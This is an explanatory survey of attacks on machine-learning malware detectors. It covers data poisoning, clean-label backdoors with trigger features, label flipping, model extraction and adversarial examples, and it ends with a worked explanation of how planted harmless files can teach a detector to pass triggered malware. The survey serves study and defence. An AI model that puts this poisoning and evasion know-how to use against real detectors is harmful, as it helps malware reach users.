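# Practical security gaps in machine-learning malware detection beyond adversarial examples

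## How a learned malware detector is built and where it can be attacked

Malware is software that harms the people who run it, such as ransomware, spyware, or phone apps that quietly send paid text messages. Antivirus companies long caught it mainly with signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have found in malicious files. Signatures work well on files that somebody has already analysed but poorly on new ones, which is the main reason researchers and companies turned to machine learning. A learned detector classifies files with a rule that a training program has fitted to a large collection of files labelled malicious or harmless. The rule is meant to work on files outside that collection too.

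Most research on attacking learned malware detectors concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a trained model misclassifies them. An attacker can also plant files in the training data, corrupt the labels, copy the detector by sending it queries, or exploit the program that turns a file into numbers. Each of these attacks uses an ordinary part of how a detector is built or used.

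### One file, four stages

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector as a dataset, a feature extractor and a classifier. The dataset D holds pairs (z, y), where z is a file and y is its label. The feature extractor φ turns a file into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). The classifier computes a score s(x) and flags the file if the score is greater than a threshold t. Developers build the dataset, extract the features, train the classifier and deploy it, and after some time they repeat this with newer files.

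Suppose an unfamiliar Windows installer appears on a download site. Somebody uploads it to an aggregation service such as VirusTotal, which runs the file through many antivirus engines and shares their verdicts. These engines are commercial scanners that combine byte patterns, rules, reputation data and often learned models. A developer collecting training data fetches the installer and, in much of the research, labels it using those verdicts. The developer also chooses which other files to keep, from which months, and in what ratio of malicious to harmless.

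The best-known public collection of this kind for Windows is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which contains data on 1.1 million programs and comes with a feature extractor and a trained model. Anderson and Roth reserved files from the last two months of 2017 for testing, so that the model would be tested on software newer than its training files. They published features and identifying hashes but not the programs themselves, because copyright law often forbids redistributing benign commercial software. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 edition. A successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents.

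Poorly chosen training files can make a detector unreliable even without an attacker. Anderson and Roth ran an older free tool, the Adobe Malware Classifier, on their test files, and it flagged 53% of the harmless ones. One suspected cause is that the tool's harmless training files were largely Windows components, so the model learned to distinguish Windows components from everything else. Outdated training data might also explain the result, and Anderson and Roth did not determine the cause.

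The feature extractor then turns the installer into numbers. It can use static analysis, which inspects a file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the file, usually on an isolated machine called a sandbox, and records what it does. EMBER uses only static analysis. Its extractor parses the installer's headers, sections, and lists of imported and exported functions. It also computes some features that need no parsing, such as how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and how many web addresses appear in the text. The first version produced a list of 2,351 numbers.

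Parsing can fail, and malicious files often have malformed structures. The extractor that Joyce and colleagues released therefore has 88 features that record parsing errors and warnings. If the extractor cannot parse a file at all, the classifier receives only the features that need no parsing.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) has a similar role in Android research. It extracts eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware, permissions and components it uses. The other four come from the app's code and include sensitive system calls and network addresses. The apps studied contained about 545,000 distinct strings. Each string is one feature, with the value 1 if an app contains it and 0 otherwise.

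In the third stage a training program fits the classifier. EMBER's standard model adds up the outputs of a hundred small decision trees. Drebin's is simpler still. Every string has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the strings present in the app:

s(x) = Σ wₛ, over all strings s in the app.

In the malware family FakeInstaller, for example, a call that sends text messages added 1.12 to an app's score on average, and requesting permission to send them added 0.84. Such a model is easy to explain to a user, but an attacker who can shift its weights also has a fairly clear idea of which ones to shift.

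The threshold t sets the trade-off between recall, the share of malware the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files it wrongly flags. Lowering t raises both. With t at 0.871, EMBER's model caught about 93% of the malware in the test set and flagged less than 0.1% of the harmless files. Drebin caught 94% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Those two results are not a fair comparison, partly because the platforms differ and partly because Drebin's evaluation split the apps at random, whereas EMBER's split its files by date. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, point out that the public Drebin data carry no dates, so anyone who reuses them may train on malware that appeared after the malware in the test. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that a developer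 who picks the detection threshold on the test files gets an overly favorable result and may not see the same balance of detections and false alarms in real use. EMBER's threshold of 0.871 seems to have been picked this way, which does little harm in a benchmark but would matter in a product.

In the fourth stage, the detector classifies new files. Drebin trains on a central machine and sends the phone only the finished model, about 280 kilobytes; other detectors run on servers. When a customer downloads our installer, the same φ converts it into numbers, and the classifier compares its score with t. Over the following months, the detector becomes less accurate because of concept drift, the change in malware and harmless software over time. Developers respond by adding newly confirmed malware to the dataset and retraining. Each retraining gives an attacker who can place files in the collection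 another chance to influence the model.

A commercial product contains more than a learned model. Joyce and colleagues report that the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal use signatures, hand-written heuristics and machine learning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) stress in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the model is one component in a larger system. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known signature may never reach a model, and a human analyst may review an alarm before any response. An attack that defeats EMBER's model in a laboratory has therefore overcome only one layer of a commercial product's defenses.

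### Where each attack enters

An attack on the training data does no damage until the deployed detector lets malware through. He et al. still assign each attack to the earliest stage it affects, because that is where a developer would want to stop it.

Data poisoning occurs at the first stage, when the attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model makes errors the attacker wants. These errors may be general, or they may occur only when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called a trigger. The second kind of poisoning creates a backdoor. A model with a backdoor can score well on every ordinary test, but to exploit it the attacker must both alter the training data and later supply a file that carries the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

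In clean-label poisoning, every planted file keeps its correct label. This suits malware detection, where an outsider can often submit files but cannot directly control how the developer labels them. In label spoofing, the attacker causes antivirus engines to mislabel a file, and the wrong label later enters someone's training data.

Studies of poisoning report a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. To interpret it, readers need to know whether it is a percentage of all the training data or only of the malware. Drebin's collection had 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so a rate of one per cent could mean about 1,290 apps or about 56.

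At the second stage, the attacker targets the extractor. Obfuscation rewrites or encrypts parts of a program so that static analysis no longer finds the features that indicate malware, and other methods stop the analysis from finishing. The developer mostly controls the third stage, and He et al. found no published attack on malware detectors that starts there.

Adversarial examples and model extraction both belong to the fourth stage. In model extraction, the attacker queries the detector and uses its outputs to build a copy. The copy is one kind of surrogate model, which is the attacker's own approximation of the target. The attacker can study it without sending any more queries to the real detector.

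Most of these experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but definitions of the rate vary. A detector with 95% recall misses 5% of malicious files before anyone attacks it, so a study that counts those files as successes would have a success rate of 5% even if the attack had no effect.

Security engineers sort harms into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when the training data, the extractor or the model leaks. Integrity fails when someone corrupts a component or a verdict, most often so that malware passes as harmless. Availability fails when people can no longer use the system for its purpose. NIST lists model extraction under "privacy", the usual term in research on attacks against machine learning. Security engineers call the same harm a loss of confidentiality.

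| Attack | Enters at | What the attacker needs | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Dataset | A way to put files into the training data or change them there | Integrity, or availability if the detector becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Dataset | The same, plus a later file with the trigger | Integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | Dataset | A way to get files collected, without control of labels | Integrity or availability |
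| Label spoofing | Dataset | A way to mislead the engines that supply labels | Integrity or availability |
| Obfuscation or blocked analysis | Feature extraction | Control over the attacker's own file | Integrity of the verdict; sometimes availability of the extractor |
| Adversarial example | Deployment | Control over the file, and usually some knowledge of the model or its answers | Integrity |
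| Model extraction | Deployment | Answers to queries | Confidentiality |

The categories overlap in practice. A file that crashes the extractor makes it unavailable, and if the product then lets the file through, the verdict is also wrong.

### Feature space and file space

An attacker changes files, but the classifier receives only numbers computed from them. Feature-space changes are made to those numbers. File-space changes, which many papers call problem-space changes, are made to a real file that must still work afterwards. The gap between the two is small for images, because an image with one changed pixel is still an image. For software, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes the mapping φ from files to features as usually neither invertible nor differentiable. This means an attacker usually cannot compute a file from a list of numbers, or use calculus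 to trace a desired change in the score back to particular bytes.

Some combinations of EMBER feature values cannot describe any real file. The extractor records what share of the file each byte value makes up, and the 256 shares must add up to one. If one share is raised and the rest stay the same, no file can match the result. Adding real bytes to raise that share also changes the file size and probably several other features. In Drebin, changing the text-message permission from 1 to 0 lowers the score, but an app without that permission could not send the paid messages it was built to send.

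Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this into a formula. Let z be a file with features x, let δ be the change in features that the attacker would like, and let T be a change to the file. Then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for side-effect features, the extra changes that come along because the file has to remain valid. A new system call, for instance, needs proper parameters and whatever other code it depends on. The side effects may push the score either way, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance. The altered file must also keep its behaviour, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

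Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real file can succeed only if there is a successful change in feature space within the limits that real files impose on feature values. Such a change is also sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted change in feature values through some valid change to the file. Image attacks can meet this second condition. For software, often no file has exactly the target feature values, so the attacker has to search for one that comes close enough.

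Their proofs concern finished models, but the same gap applies to poisoning. An outsider who submits files for collection needs real files. An experiment that edits the stored training numbers directly relies on the assumption that the attacker either has access to the developer's database or could make files that produce those numbers. Such an experiment can still show that the training method is fragile, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

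### Why false alarms are a security matter

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than half of a detector's alarms can be false when harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones with a detector that has this rate and a recall of 95%. The detector will raise 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of a million) and 950 true ones (95% of a thousand).

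When harmless files outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one, even a detector that works as intended can raise more false alarms than true ones, because its tiny error rate applies to so many harmless files. Test sets tend to hide this. EMBER's has 100,000 files of each kind, so at the threshold of 0.871 the same detector raises about 93,000 true alarms and fewer than 100 false ones, which looks almost perfect. *Dos and Don'ts*, by Arp and colleagues, gives an artificial example with one attack per hundred harmless cases. The usual plot of recall against false-positive rate looks excellent, but the share of alarms that are correct is too low for many practical uses.

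Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-positive rate has to be. In the example above, the rate would have to be 0.005% for 95% of the alarms to be correct, which is one-twentieth of the rate assumed. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, but the main result they report for their own baseline model is a recall of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the company's files, that would mean 10,000 false alarms and about 945 true ones.

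How much false alarms matter depends on who is scanning. In the Drebin paper, Arp and colleagues defend a false-positive rate of 1% by noting that the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a typical owner would see less than one false alarm. That seems reasonable for a single phone, but the argument does not apply to an app store or a large company.

He et al. count a high false-positive rate as a harm to availability, because it can make a detector unusable. An attacker can cause this harm without getting any malware past the detector, by poisoning the training data so that it flags popular harmless programs. If the product deletes what it flags, customers lose working software. If it only warns them, they may learn to dismiss the warnings, or the vendor may raise the detection threshold to reduce complaints. Raising the threshold lets more malware through. For the EMBER model,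 cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowered recall from about 98.2% to 93.0%, so it missed about 52 more of every 1,000 malicious files.

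## What researchers study and what practitioners report

In their review, He and colleagues list 33 attacks on learned malware detectors, of which 19 are adversarial examples and 14 are poisoning, model extraction or attacks on feature extraction. Practitioners, who build or protect machine-learning systems, rank these threats differently, and some doubt that any deserves much of their budget.

### What the published work covers

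He and colleagues started from papers that six leading security conferences and journals published between 2019 and 2024. They then followed the reference lists backwards, which is why their table reaches back to 2007. They dropped papers that had nothing to do with the security of learned malware detectors and applied five further exclusion rules from an earlier review of Android research. The table they ended up with has 59 rows, 33 for attacks and 26 for defenses. A count by stage gives the following:

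| Stage | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 6 | 0 |
| Feature extraction | 7 | 8 |
| Training the classifier | 0 | 13 |
| Deployment | 20 | 5 |

All six dataset attacks are poisoning attacks. Of the 20 deployment attacks, 19 use adversarial examples, and the other, by Rigaki and Garcia, copies antivirus engines. Most of the 13 training-stage defenses also try to make the classifier harder to fool with adversarial examples, so researchers' interest in adversarial examples is even stronger than the deployment row suggests.

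Of the 59 rows, 55 concern integrity, eight concern availability and one, Rigaki and Garcia's attack, concerns confidentiality. Five rows count under both integrity and availability. He and colleagues found no defense for malware detectors that protects the confidentiality of the model. They mention differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one training record, but say that nobody has yet adapted it for this purpose.

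Availability is only slightly better covered, since just two of its eight rows in the table are attacks. One, from 2007, defeats static analysis. The other, from 2014, poisons a program that groups malware by behaviour, a task related to detection but not quite the same. The table contains no modern study of poisoning meant to make a detector useless, for example by causing false alarms on popular programs. He et al. single out this kind of poisoning as a neglected danger.

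These counts come from 59 entries that He and colleagues call "representative" without explaining how they chose them from the wider pool. Their text also cites two studies, from 2016 and 2017, that recovered signatures and detection logic from antivirus products, and adding these to the table would triple the confidentiality count. A fuller count would probably still show the imbalance, because the text cites well over a dozen adversarial-example papers that the table also omits, but the table's percentages are not reliable estimates of shares of the whole literature.

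The zero for dataset defenses depends partly on how defenses are classified. He and colleagues report that a 2023 method by Qi and colleagues, which searches a training set for poisoned files, worked against one attack on Windows malware detectors. A reader could reasonably count that method as a dataset defense. Their broader complaint still seems fair. Most defenses that researchers have tried against poisoned malware data come from other fields and have performed poorly in the malware experiments.

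None of the 26 defenses had been tested on a real-world system, whereas some of the attacks had. One attack on Android detectors, for example, succeeded about 90% of the time against commercial antivirus engines. This difference is probably due in part to access, since anyone can submit a file to a commercial scanner but only the vendor can install a new defense inside one. Vendors may well test defenses privately, so the finding does not establish whether the published defenses would work in a product.

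The table also lists how much knowledge each attack assumes. Three of the six poisoning attacks assume perfect knowledge of the dataset, the feature extractor and the classifier, and the other three assume partial knowledge. None assumes an attacker with no knowledge, which He and colleagues consider the usual situation in practice, but seven of the 19 adversarial-example attacks do. There is therefore less research on poisoning than on adversarial examples, and by this measure it is also less realistic.

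### Why adversarial examples dominate

He and colleagues tentatively suggest that the deployment stage is crowded because outsiders interact directly with the detector there. Several other causes seem likely, and the evidence for them varies.

Apruzzese and colleagues trace the popularity of adversarial machine learning to a demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues that slightly altered images could fool deep neural networks. They also found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at the four most prestigious security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their experiments on images, and about 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 52% considered attacks on a trained model's predictions. Malware researchers borrowed heavily from the work on images. One well-known Android attack adapts two methods designed for images, and the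 most common way of hardening a malware classifier, training it on adversarial examples, also comes from image research. The supply of ready-made methods plausibly also steered researchers toward the topic, though this is an inference.

Public datasets and fixed models probably had a similar influence on researchers' choice of topic, though this is again an inference. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the 88 papers used benchmark data and only 20% experimented on real systems. Good malware data are scarce because labelling takes expertise and companies rarely share well-labelled collections. A researcher with a public dataset and a trained model can start work on adversarial examples immediately. A poisoning experiment requires retraining the model for every setting, and a study of updates needs dated files covering months or years.

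A third possible reason is that evasion is easy to measure. A study can report it as the share of altered files that pass the detector. A poisoning study has to report the effect on the attacker's chosen files, the effect on everything else and the poisoning rate. A model extraction study has to report how closely the copy agrees with the original and how many queries it took. This explanation is a guess based on the form of the experiments, and neither He and colleagues nor Apruzzese and colleagues propose it.

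Apruzzese and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot inspect the code or components of most commercial systems, and sometimes cannot even see their output. A researcher who doesn't know a system's design can hardly build a realistic substitute for it. This lack of access probably hinders research on poisoning more than research on adversarial examples. A researcher can send a file to a closed product and look at the verdict, but cannot see how the vendor selects training files, checks their labels or tests an update before customers receive it.

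Researchers also have good reason to focus on adversarial examples. Malware authors want their files to run undetected, and an adversarial example tests directly whether a file can do so. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a real attacker would poison a dataset only to evade the detector later. If an easy change to the file achieves the same result, the attacker has no reason to tamper with the training data.

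The other argument for the focus is that defenses should hold up in the worst case. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Researchers use it to justify studying attackers with complete knowledge of the model. A reviewer of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* considered it reasonable to design a defense for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defense that works only as long as the attacker has not heard of it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research should test against all-knowing attackers, but they add that a company with a limited budget will sensibly deal with common threats first.

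The worst-case argument justifies the assumption of perfect knowledge in many of these papers, but it also supports assuming a strong attacker at every stage. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier might as easily have gained access to the training data. The argument therefore does little to explain why so few of the papers concern poisoning or extraction.

### What attackers do to working systems

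Apruzzese's team includes people from Meta, the security company Norton and a firm specializing in machine-learning security, and it used those connections to examine systems that outsiders rarely see. The main case studies cover spam and phishing, and malware appears only in an appendix, so most of what follows applies to malware detectors by analogy.

The first case is Facebook's spam defense, which has four layers. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behavior, such as posting far more than an ordinary user would. Only the fourth examines the content itself, and the deep-learning models that researchers often attack are used mostly there. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Many published attacks rely on sending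 thousands of variants and observing the responses, which is the kind of traffic the first layer is meant to block.

For phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector that judges web pages by their appearance. They restricted the search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain that month and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were old and easy to carry out. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Nothing suggested that anyone had calculated the changes from a model's gradients, which can be used to find the small changes that would move its score most.

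Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that attackers computed their changes, because a lucky guess and a computed change can look alike. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. An effective adversarial example would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks are common and partly successful, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

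A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts have a similar limitation, because an attack can appear in the database only if its victim notices it and decides to publish it.

Competitions give a better view of effort, because the organizers can watch every team. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that all of them passed seven detectors. Four teams succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries, which would make the 320-query attack the easiest. But that attack came from a team of two who made their last submission on day 42, after seeing the other teams' scores, while one person completed the 608-query entry in 12 days. The team with almost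 10,000 queries had probably automated the job and spent little time on it themselves. A study that reports only the number of queries can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order of effort.

The malware contest, held in 2020, began with a round for defenders. Each detector had to catch at least 90% of malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get them past the detectors while keeping the programs working. The winning defense combined signatures, learned models and a check for attackers probing it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector. They packaged each program inside another, a technique that needs no gradients and was well known long before the contest.

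Even detectors built for a contest about evasion could fail against a simple method. This supports the view that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, and it suggests that adding a few components may not make a detector safe. Contest entries are much smaller than commercial products, which can use reputation data, monitor programs as they run and have staff investigate new threats.

The only malware specialists from industry who speak at length in the paper work at Sophos, a British antivirus company. In July 2022 its chief AI scientist, Joshua Saxe, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not a top priority for his team. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, made an economic argument. He said that calculating how to change a file is cheap, but engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no shared recognizable mark is expensive. He bet that if someone used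 most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool.

Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that his group had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that certain designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were partly right, since Sophos was talking about mass attacks while researchers often have in mind a careful attacker with one target. Berlin's bet has little bearing on a file that only one company receives. His argument also depends on the cost of engineering such a tool in 2022, and it would weaken if that cost fell.

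### What practitioners say

Researchers have also asked practitioners directly. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report interviews that their team at Microsoft held with 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and to the person responsible for security, who in small organizations were sometimes the same. They went through a list of attacks and asked which would hurt the organization most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing and four models with backdoors. Only two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations, although each could pick only one.)

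This ranking nearly reverses the research priorities, but it reflects worries. Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most were reacting to a list they had just heard. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. One analyst thought attacks on machine learning looked futuristic and was more worried about conventional attacks: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

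In the interviews, 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks because large companies had released them. The sample leaned toward the United States and Europe and left out startups. It is unclear whether the ten cybersecurity organizations in the sample made malware detectors.

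Later studies that Apruzzese and colleagues collected had similar results. In a 2022 study, about a third of the developers felt insecure about attacks on machine learning, and most did not understand the subject well enough to protect a system in use. A 2021 study found that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models left those models unprotected. This matters for malware detection because some detectors, such as Drebin, run on the customer's phone. An attacker who can copy the model from the phone does not need to reconstruct it through queries.

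For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America, in spring and summer 2023. Of these, 13.7% were at cybersecurity companies. The survey asked more about what an outsider could read, change or query than about what respondents feared. That makes the answers more useful for judging attacks, since someone may know who can reach a dataset without having heard of poisoning.

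Of the respondents, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders had access to both the training data and the finished model, which a backdoor requires. Finished models were more exposed, with 34.6% of respondents describing a system open to adversarial examples from an attacker who could send inputs but not see inside the model. Only 4.1% described one whose internals were also accessible. For 35.3%, outsiders could send queries and read the answers, which is what most model extraction requires. These figures make the research focus on finished models look quite reasonable.

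However, the average leaves out a lot. About 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed still said that some of it came from public sources, where an attacker could have planted malicious data before it was collected. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models trained by other organizations, which could contain backdoors or have been trained on poisoned data.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents had such a system, because most took either very little or a great deal of data from public sources. Only 4.8% of respondents allowed outsiders between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range in which many published attacks operate. Another 36.5% allowed none, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and a further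 15% set no limit.

This description fits malware detection poorly. A company that predicts machine failures can train on its own records, but a malware detection company has to collect files made by strangers, many of them criminals. A vendor's database may be closed to outsiders even though anyone can upload a file to a service that supplies it. The 71.6% figure for closed training data is therefore weak evidence of how many malware detectors an outsider could poison. The criticism that poisoning rates are unrealistic also applies less to this field. The earlier survey of poisoning concentrated on images, and several of the malware experiments that He and colleagues describe used rates well below 1%.

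The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Nine had worked in security and ten with machine learning. Those with an education in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. An education in machine learning had no detectable effect, though with 12 people a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The result is compatible with the earlier interviews, in which few people knew both subjects.

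None of these three samples has malware specialists as a separate group. The Microsoft interviews and the survey of 271 both include cybersecurity companies, but that label also covers firms that sell firewalls, investigate break-ins or manage passwords. The only evidence about people who build malware detectors comes from a few employees of one vendor in a public argument. It helps explain their reasoning but can't be used to estimate how common their opinion is.

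### How far ordinary security measures go

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) takes a more general version of Sophos's position. It argues that most companies should put ordinary protections around a model before they try to make the model itself robust, meaning hard for an adversary to mislead. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

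They support the argument with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a company gives up by switching to a robust model. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its expected cost per input is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

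The robust model treats attacks like any other input and gets both wrong at the rate 1 − A + z. Its expected cost is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error cost the same, the two models break even at z = Ap. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. The extra cost of training makes this condition stricter. If that cost is D per input the model will handle, the robust model is worth training only if an error costs more than D/(Ap − z). If z is at least Ap, the robust model isn't worth training, however much an error costs.

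The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a loan. An ordinary borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones. All the malicious files are adversarial examples that would evade its ordinary detector, which is 99.9% accurate on the harmless files. If a missed attack costs the same as a false alarm, a robust detector can give up only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy before it becomes the worse choice. If a missed attack costs as much as 100 false alarms, it can give up about nine points.

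A nine-point drop in accuracy would mean roughly 90,000 extra errors, nearly all of them false alarms, and no security team would keep such a product switched on. The formula treats the last false alarm as no more harmful than the first. It also combines missed malware and false alarms in one accuracy figure, whereas a vendor first sets a tolerable false-positive rate and then measures how much malware the detector can catch. The model is useful for showing why rare attacks seldom justify a defense that greatly reduces accuracy, but it is too coarse to determine whether such a defense is worthwhile for a malware detector.

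The argument's stronger point is that a company can often block an attack outside the model. Raff and colleagues class some attacks as "solvable", meaning that they are possible but a known technique handles them well. For instance, cryptographic signatures can reveal whether someone has changed a training file since the company stored it, and differential privacy can limit what someone can learn from a model about its training records. Facebook's filter for automated traffic, a more ordinary measure, obstructs anyone who needs thousands of queries to copy or fool a model.

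Malware detection is a hard case for this approach. Raff and colleagues themselves list it, with fraud and intrusion detection, among the applications where the risk matters most. They expect few attacks on a model that only a company's own staff use, but a malware detector can never have that protection because it exists to examine files from attackers.

Signing training files helps against an intruder who tampers with the database, but not against a file that a stranger uploaded with malicious intent, because the signature only shows that the file has not changed since the vendor received it. Similarly, a vendor can limit queries to its own servers, but VirusTotal shows each engine's verdict to people who submit files, and a customer who has the product installed can test files on a disconnected computer for as long as they like.

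## Experiments that poison the training files

Malware detectors learn partly from files that strangers supply, which gives attackers a possible way to tamper with training. To test the effects, researchers have planted files or false labels in training sets, trained detectors on them and measured the damage. All of these experiments ran in laboratories, so they are good evidence of how poisoned data affects a detector but much weaker evidence of whether a vendor would let such data into its training set.

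### Two nested problems

Poisoning is harder to plan than an adversarial example because the model under attack does not exist yet. Let D be the developer's clean training data, P the planted files, and θ the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights in Drebin. The training program picks the θ with the smallest loss L, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers, on the whole collection:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimizes L(D ∪ P; θ).

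The attacker chooses P knowing that this will happen:

P* = the P that minimizes A(θ*(P)), with at most n files in P.

A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Finding P is a two-level optimization problem because testing each candidate P requires training a model in full.

The choice of A separates the two kinds of poisoning. An attacker who wants general degradation sets A = −L(T; θ*), where T is a set of ordinary files, so the best poison is whatever makes the detector worst at its job. An attacker who wants a backdoor sets

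A = L(malware with the trigger, labelled harmless; θ*) + v · L(T; θ*),

where v is a positive weight. The loss on ordinary files now has the opposite sign. The attacker wants the detector to stay accurate on them so that the developer sees nothing wrong and ships it.

The crudest general attack uses no optimization. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) swapped the labels of a random 10% and then 20% of the training files in each class, and retrained eight kinds of model. Their data described 216,352 Windows files with 54 features each. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a file by its most similar training files, fell from 97.4% accuracy on the test files to 86.6% with 10% of labels swapped and 82.2% with 20%. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much as Drebin does, fell from 92.3% to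 83.3% and then 77.6%.

Some of the other results are hard to trust. About 65% of the files were malware, so a program that flagged everything would be right about 65% of the time. Before any poisoning, the decision tree was right on only 59.7% of the test files, compared with 99.96% of its training files. The small neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% when a tenth of its labels were wrong, although Aryal and colleagues write that every model got worse. These results suggest a fault in the test set-up, or models so badly fitted that the poison was not their main problem. An outsider would also struggle to carry out the attack, since poisoning even 10% of the labels means changing about 18,000 of them.

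### How correct labels can teach a wrong rule

A backdoor needs far fewer files and no false labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) describe their paper, *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, as the first study of clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Their attacker gives harmless programs the same combination of feature values and submits them to a service that collects files. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless. After a developer trains a classifier on them, the attacker puts the same combination into malware.

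So far, only harmless files have that combination, so the training program can lower its loss by treating it as evidence that a file is harmless. In a model like Drebin's, the trigger's strings would get negative weights. If 30 such strings each had a weight of −0.1, adding them all to a malicious app would lower its score by 3, more than cancelling the 1.96 points that the call and the permission for sending text messages added to the average FakeInstaller app. In a decision tree, a branch that tests for the trigger's values can lead to a group that contains only harmless training files, and malware with the trigger would end up in the same group.

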